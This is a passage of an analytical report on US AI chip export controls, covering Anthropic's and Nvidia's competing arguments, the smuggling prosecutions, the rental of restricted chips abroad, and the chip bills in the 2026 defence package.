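Anthropic also supported the rule's caps on foreign data centres for a reason less related to China. It warned that the United States could depend on other countries for computing power within three to five years. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Chinese companies dominated solar panels and batteries, which began as American products. Foreign governments were offering money and energy to companies that would build AI data centres on their territory. Because chips were scarce, installing them abroad would leave fewer for data centres in the United States.

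The comparison with solar manufacturing is loose, because that industry went to Chinese competitors, whereas a data centre in the Gulf or Malaysia would probably use American chips and might well have an American owner. Anthropic had also proposed a different remedy in March, when it blamed the risk of relocation on a lack of electricity and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, along with faster permits. If companies go abroad to find power, a cap on foreign sites keeps them from leaving but doesn't supply the electricity they need to build at home.

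In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025), an executive vice-president at the cloud company Oracle, argued Oracle's case against the caps. He supported keeping the newest chips from China but called the Diffusion Rule "incomprehensible and unworkable". Under the rule, an approved American cloud company could place at most 25 per cent of its computing power across all second-tier countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. Three countries at the maximum would use 21 per cent, leaving 4 per cent for about 140 others. Glueck concluded that most of the world would get nothing from these suppliers.

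That follows only if the companies fill a few countries to the limit, but they could spread their allowance across more countries. His complaint about security was more serious. The rule required approved companies to meet a US government standard called FedRAMP High at their data centres abroad. Glueck wrote that the standard requires a site under American jurisdiction, so no foreign data centre could comply, even in a close ally. He also pointed out that the percentages were not tied to any particular danger, since a company that installed more gaming chips in the United States could export more AI chips.

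Glueck expected customers who could not get American chips to buy Chinese ones and use more of them to make up for their lower performance. CloudMatrix shows that this is technically possible. But Huawei was struggling to supply China in 2025 and could hardly have supplied 140 other countries too. Oracle's warning was more plausible for the 2030s than for the two years in which Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive.

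The administration dropped the rule before the caps applied, so neither prediction was tested. The rule BIS adopted in November 2026 is closer to Glueck's advice to decide where the threats are and write a rule for those. BIS chose its five countries because of the risk of diversion to China.

### Nvidia's reply and the smuggling cases

Nvidia's public reply targeted Anthropic's account of smuggling. Anthropic's comment had described smugglers hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing graphics chips with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 1 May 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about how people smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics". The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its filing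 and answered that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

Both incidents happened, and TechSpot noted that customs officers had photographed the goods. Neither involved AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, the woman with the false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones from Macau into mainland China. Alder Lake processors are ordinary PC parts, so she was more likely avoiding import taxes than American export controls.

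Hong Kong Customs (2023) found the 280 kilograms of lobsters in the boot of a car with 70 graphics cards. It valued the load at about HK$600,000, or $76,500. According to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*, the cards appear to have been Quadro K2200s, an old entry-level Nvidia product with 4 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia wrongly suggested that Anthropic had made the stories up, but it was right that they provide no evidence of how AI servers reach China.

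In Anthropic's next, seemingly much larger example, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China between 2020 and 2023. These chips were worth about $226 each. Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s implies about $23,500 each, roughly a hundred times as much, so the whole consignment was worth about as much as 510 H100s. The article that Anthropic cited, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, explains that the chips convert analogue signals to digital ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* describes them as communication chips that South Korea restricts because they could be used in weapons. The smuggling also began two years before the United States introduced its AI chip controls.

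The fourth case was much stronger. Prosecutors in Singapore had accused local companies of fraud over servers worth $390 million. If the chips accounted for the entire price, the servers could have held at most about 16,600 H100s, which is still a serious quantity.

By July 2026 the case had grown to four people and four companies, and there was no verdict. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of a group called Aperia allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers. A fourth man allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Police have also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about 55 million Singapore dollars, which they believe one defendant bought partly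 with the proceeds.

The charges are for lying to suppliers and laundering money, not for breaking American export rules. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had alleged a scheme to send the servers to DeepSeek, but the police statement mentions neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia. The link to DeepSeek seems to come from an American investigation into whether the company had bought restricted chips through third countries. Singapore Law Watch describes that investigation as the background to the arrests.

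American prosecutors have since brought larger cases. In the largest, a Supermicro co-founder and two associates allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers, starting around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large.

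According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that the group showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. They also allege that on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another.

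In another case, Operation Gatekeeper, officials seized more than $50 million of advanced chips, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips, and allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

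Many of these allegations still await trial, but together with the guilty pleas they support Anthropic's central claim that smuggling was an organized business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They also fit its description of chips moving through apparently legitimate companies in third countries. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors said exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. The Diffusion Rule would have required one for large orders to both countries, as BIS now does.

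A lower limit on small orders would have mattered less. Moving $2.5 billion of servers in $40 million orders takes more than sixty purchases, and the yearly limit would have forced the smugglers to find dozens of separate buyers. The Supermicro group allegedly got past inspectors, which is a stronger argument for the enforcement spending Anthropic wanted from BIS.

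## The dispute over chip sales and rented computing since mid-2025

From mid-2025, Anthropic argued with Nvidia, the White House and eventually much of its own industry over what chips and computing power Chinese companies should be able to buy or rent lawfully. This was harder to agree on than smuggling, which nobody in Washington defended.

### Jensen Huang's case for selling

On an Nvidia earnings call on 28 May 2025, Huang told investors that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was now "clearly wrong". He argued that China would have AI with or without Nvidia, so the US could influence only whose chips China used.

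On this view, customers that Nvidia loses to a ban buy from Huawei instead. Their money pays for Huawei's next design, and their engineers find faults in its chips and software that Huawei would not find alone. In Taipei earlier that month, Huang had called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

His argument about software also applies outside China. Moving a large program from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to another company's chips is slow and expensive, which keeps developers with Nvidia. If they moved to Huawei, the same difficulty would keep them there. Nvidia says half of the world's AI researchers are in China. Many of their models are free to download, and if those models run best on Huawei's chips, data centre operators in Brazil or Indonesia have a reason to buy Huawei too.

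Huang also doubted that a shortage of chips would hold Chinese researchers back for long. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", pointing to its cheap electricity and lighter regulation. Within hours, Nvidia published a milder statement from him saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

Huang's public quarrel with Amodei began over jobs, after Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work. At a Paris technology conference in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so dangerous and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei told the Big Technology podcast in July that this was an "outrageous lie". He said he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices.

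### Anthropic's objections to the H20 and H200

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, days after reversing its restrictions on the H20. Anthropic praised most of the plan, including a passage on denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, but said the H20 decision contradicted that passage. Anthropic conceded that Huawei's chips beat the H20 in raw computing power, but said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed and that Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips.

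The H20's memory is modestly faster than that of Huawei's 910C, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,200, so five 910Cs could do the work of four H20s where memory speed was the limit. Anthropic's objection therefore depended mostly on how many chips Huawei could make.

Nvidia's H200 has about 25% more processing power and 50% more memory speed than Huawei's 910C. On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked a Senate subcommittee to oppose sales of H200-class chips to China by any manufacturer (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He praised the administration for withholding the stronger Blackwell chips but warned that relaxing the controls could come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

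Chhabra also rejected the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted". Chhabra replied that the only addiction Beijing accepts is other countries' addiction to Chinese products. He expected Beijing to repeat its approach to 5G, in which, by his account, foreign suppliers filled gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out.

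Beijing has since behaved much as he predicted, discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding back imports of the H200. But that reduces the danger he warned about, because chips that Beijing keeps out of the country cannot train models there.

Amodei used stronger language at Davos on 20 January 2026, five days after BIS published the terms for H200 sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison conveys how dangerous he expects powerful AI to be, but it fits chips badly. A few nuclear weapons are an immediate threat, while a few thousand H200s would change little in a country that already has capable models. Enriched uranium would have been a closer comparison, since it is a scarce input that matters in quantity and needs much more work to become a weapon.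 Amodei's argument a year earlier had been about millions of chips.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Anthropic's figures for Chinese chip production are all low, but they do not agree with each other. Chhabra testified that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American-designed chips were probably produced in about a hundred times the quantity. Together those ratios imply that China had a quarter of one per cent of American computing power. Five months later, Anthropic's *2028* cited a forecast that Huawei alone would have output equal to 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. Chhabra was counting all American designs, and an earlier year, but that can hardly explain a sixteenfold difference. His hundredfold figure may have been a ratio of total computing power instead of chip quantities.

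Other estimates vary widely. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, half the number Epoch AI reported Huawei was aiming for. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each 910C chip contains two dies, which are single pieces of processor silicon, so the plan would yield at most 800,000 chips, with the processing power of about 630,000 H100s.

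Even that plan is compatible with Anthropic's 4 per cent figure. For both to hold, Nvidia would have to sell the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in the year, or 7 million B200s, which is believable for a company with data-centre revenue of more than $100 billion a quarter. Huang's comments suggest otherwise mainly because he was comparing individual chips, and Huawei can make a respectable chip but still produce far too few. In May 2025 he said Huawei's technology was probably comparable to an H200, and the 910C does have about four-fifths of an H200's processing power.

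A shortage of that size weakens Huang's claim that lost Nvidia sales fund Huawei, at least in the short run. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban on Nvidia cannot increase the number Huawei sells this year, although it can raise the price. The H200 and MI325X chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had about 40 per cent more total processing power than Huawei would produce in the whole year under its most ambitious plan. If they had all arrived, they would have more than doubled the supply.

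Anthropic also argues, contrary to Huang's warning, that Chinese access to American chips could help Chinese companies win foreign markets. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet domestic demand. This reasoning is sound while Huawei's output is fixed, since an Nvidia chip sold in China frees a Huawei chip for use abroad. Over five or ten years, however, output can grow, and Huang's argument is then stronger because a protected home market would give Huawei the money and experience to expand.

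### Why Anthropic wants equipment controls too

Huawei can turn that money into chips only if Chinese factories have the machines to make them. Chhabra called chipmaking equipment America's "most durable leverage" in AI because China would find it very hard to copy a full set of factory machines. He wanted the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American restrictions, apply more of them to all of China, and stop supplying parts and repairs to Chinese factories. He also wanted American chipmakers to stop using Chinese machines, because buying them gives Chinese toolmakers information and credibility as well as sales.

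In *2028*, Anthropic asked the government to close gaps in the equipment controls, stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips abroad, and spend more on enforcement. It wanted Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation of American models is illegal, and AI companies to share information about distillation with one another and with the government. It argued that chip controls would also help against distillation, since training on another model's answers still takes substantial computing power. It also called for promoting American AI abroad, a goal it shares with Nvidia.

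ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with the idea that everything decisive will happen within about two years. It points out that Amodei had presented a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. A deadline that keeps getting pushed back weakens the case for urgent action. It does less damage to the case for equipment controls, which take years to have their full effect and would matter even if powerful AI came late.

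### Renting restricted chips abroad

For most of this period a Chinese company could use chips that it could not lawfully import. The arrangement worked roughly like this:

1. A data-centre company in Malaysia, with no Chinese owner, bought Nvidia servers. Shipping them there did not require a licence.
2. A Chinese developer rented the servers, often through a subsidiary in Singapore.
3. Its engineers sent their code and training data over the internet. In one case that the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, they flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives.
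4. The servers trained the model and the engineers copied the weights home. A trillion weights of one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send on a one-gigabit line.

The chips were exported only to Malaysia, which was legal. US export law covered selling chips but not using them remotely, so no one had made a restricted export to China.

The argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad is that the chips stay where the US government can put pressure on their owner, the owner can cut off a customer, and the Chinese military does not get the hardware. But the owner cannot take back a model once it has been trained. A rented chip is almost as useful for training as one in China, which is why Anthropic had already asked, in its April 2025 filing, for foreign governments to prevent such rentals.

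Chhabra told senators that controls on physical chips were "necessary but insufficient". He described a similar gap in access to AI models, which Anthropic had tried to close for its own products by changing its terms in September 2025. The old terms barred customers in China, but a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could still sign up for Claude. The new terms exclude any company under the majority control of owners headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the company itself is based. The reason Chhabra gave for the change was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with the security services.

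According to the Financial Times, an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent of Anthropic's sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year. The ban depends on knowing who the customer is. It does not apply to a company that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned, or stop people who open accounts under false names to train other models on Claude's answers. Chhabra said that, to his company's knowledge, no other leading developer had gone as far, and asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access across the industry.

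Congress has been slow to legislate on rented chips. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but BIS acted first, with its November rule on supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies. A later administration could withdraw that rule, as Trump's did with the AI Diffusion Rule, so supporters of controls want Congress to write similar limits into law.

### Three bills in the defence package

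Their best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had added his chip bill to the Senate version. Two related bills joined it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives their terms as of 4 December:

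| Bill | What it covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip sales and remote access | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Chips after export | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment | Gives allies 150 days to align their controls; requires US permission to service restricted machines in China |

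Anthropic supports all three, and Amodei called MATCH and OVERWATCH "a good first step" in June 2026, but they give him less than he wants. BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China by default. The H200, which he and Chhabra most objected to, would remain available under licence unless Congress intervened. If OVERWATCH became law this month, the Blackwell ban could end in mid-2028. Amodei thinks the next three to five years matter most, so the guaranteed ban would cover at most half of that period.

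The equipment bill has become weaker too. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get permission, which leaves much to the discretion of the officials who grant it. ASML has a lot at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported on 8 September that Anthropic was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) over the bills. ITI is a leading trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The week before, it had written to the armed services committees urging them to remove all three bills, arguing that the measures would damage American companies' position in world markets and "undermine the American tech stack". It called the 18 months "an eternity". Curi described that period as a congressional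 review, shortened from two years, whereas Faisal later described it as an outright ban with a separate 30-day review.

ITI's complaint has some merit because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. It applies most clearly to the tracking bill, which would affect buyers everywhere. Tracking need not reveal much. One proposed method times a chip's reply to a nearby server, and a reply within five milliseconds must come from within about 500 kilometres. Still, in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied having built such features, but other governments could become equally suspicious. ITI's argument is weaker against OVERWATCH, since American companies currently cannot sell Blackwell chips to China.

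*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both chipmakers were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. The year before, the White House had helped Nvidia keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. This time it gave technical advice on the text of the bills, which had support from both parties and from conservative groups such as Heritage Action.

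On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By Faisal's account, Scott's approval was the last one congressional leaders needed to release the package, which they could do within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president sign it. Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, 19 months after his company accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". Banks asked him how he could now support legislation Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting.

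Nvidia has also begun to track chips without waiting for Congress. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to run software that can locate the chips for US government audits.

### The charge of commercial motive

Amodei's position on China did not change in his essay of 12 September 2026, which mainly urged the AI industry to slow down. He repeated his requests on chips, equipment, smuggling and remote access. Puel (2026) introduced a French translation, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, by asking whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. Stan (2026) reports the Chinese government's hostile reply in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

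Chinese state media focused on Amodei's motives. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily reprinted from the Global Times, quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University as saying that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from fast-improving Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's, argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation once people think its product will decide the fate of nations. Some Americans agree, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

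Amodei had already answered part of this in July, when he denied that Anthropic had lobbied to ban models whose weights anyone can download (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). His critics had some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was the only major company that had not directly signed an industry letter supporting such models.

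Anthropic stands to gain from chip controls. They slow competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, of which Anthropic is one of the largest. An industry-wide ban on Chinese-owned customers would also stop rivals from taking the business Anthropic gave up in 2025.

But the campaign also carries commercial risks. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei attacked the sales that Nvidia most wanted to make. A company that cared only about its next few quarters would probably have kept quiet. But the risks do not prove that Anthropic had no commercial motive, because a company that expected to lose customers to Chinese models in three years might also have spoken out.

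A selfish motive would not make Anthropic wrong, either. Huawei's output doesn't depend on who cites it, and Kessler, who has no shares to sell, gave Congress a lower estimate than the one Epoch AI reported. Nvidia's interest is at least as direct, since its own sales are at stake, so dismissing arguments because of a financial stake would mean dismissing Huang's too.

Outsiders can check chip specifications, court records and licence totals for themselves. Anthropic's motives matter more for claims they cannot easily check, such as how many fraudulent accounts were distilling Claude or how close the company's unreleased models are to powerful AI. Amodei's case for acting quickly depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives.
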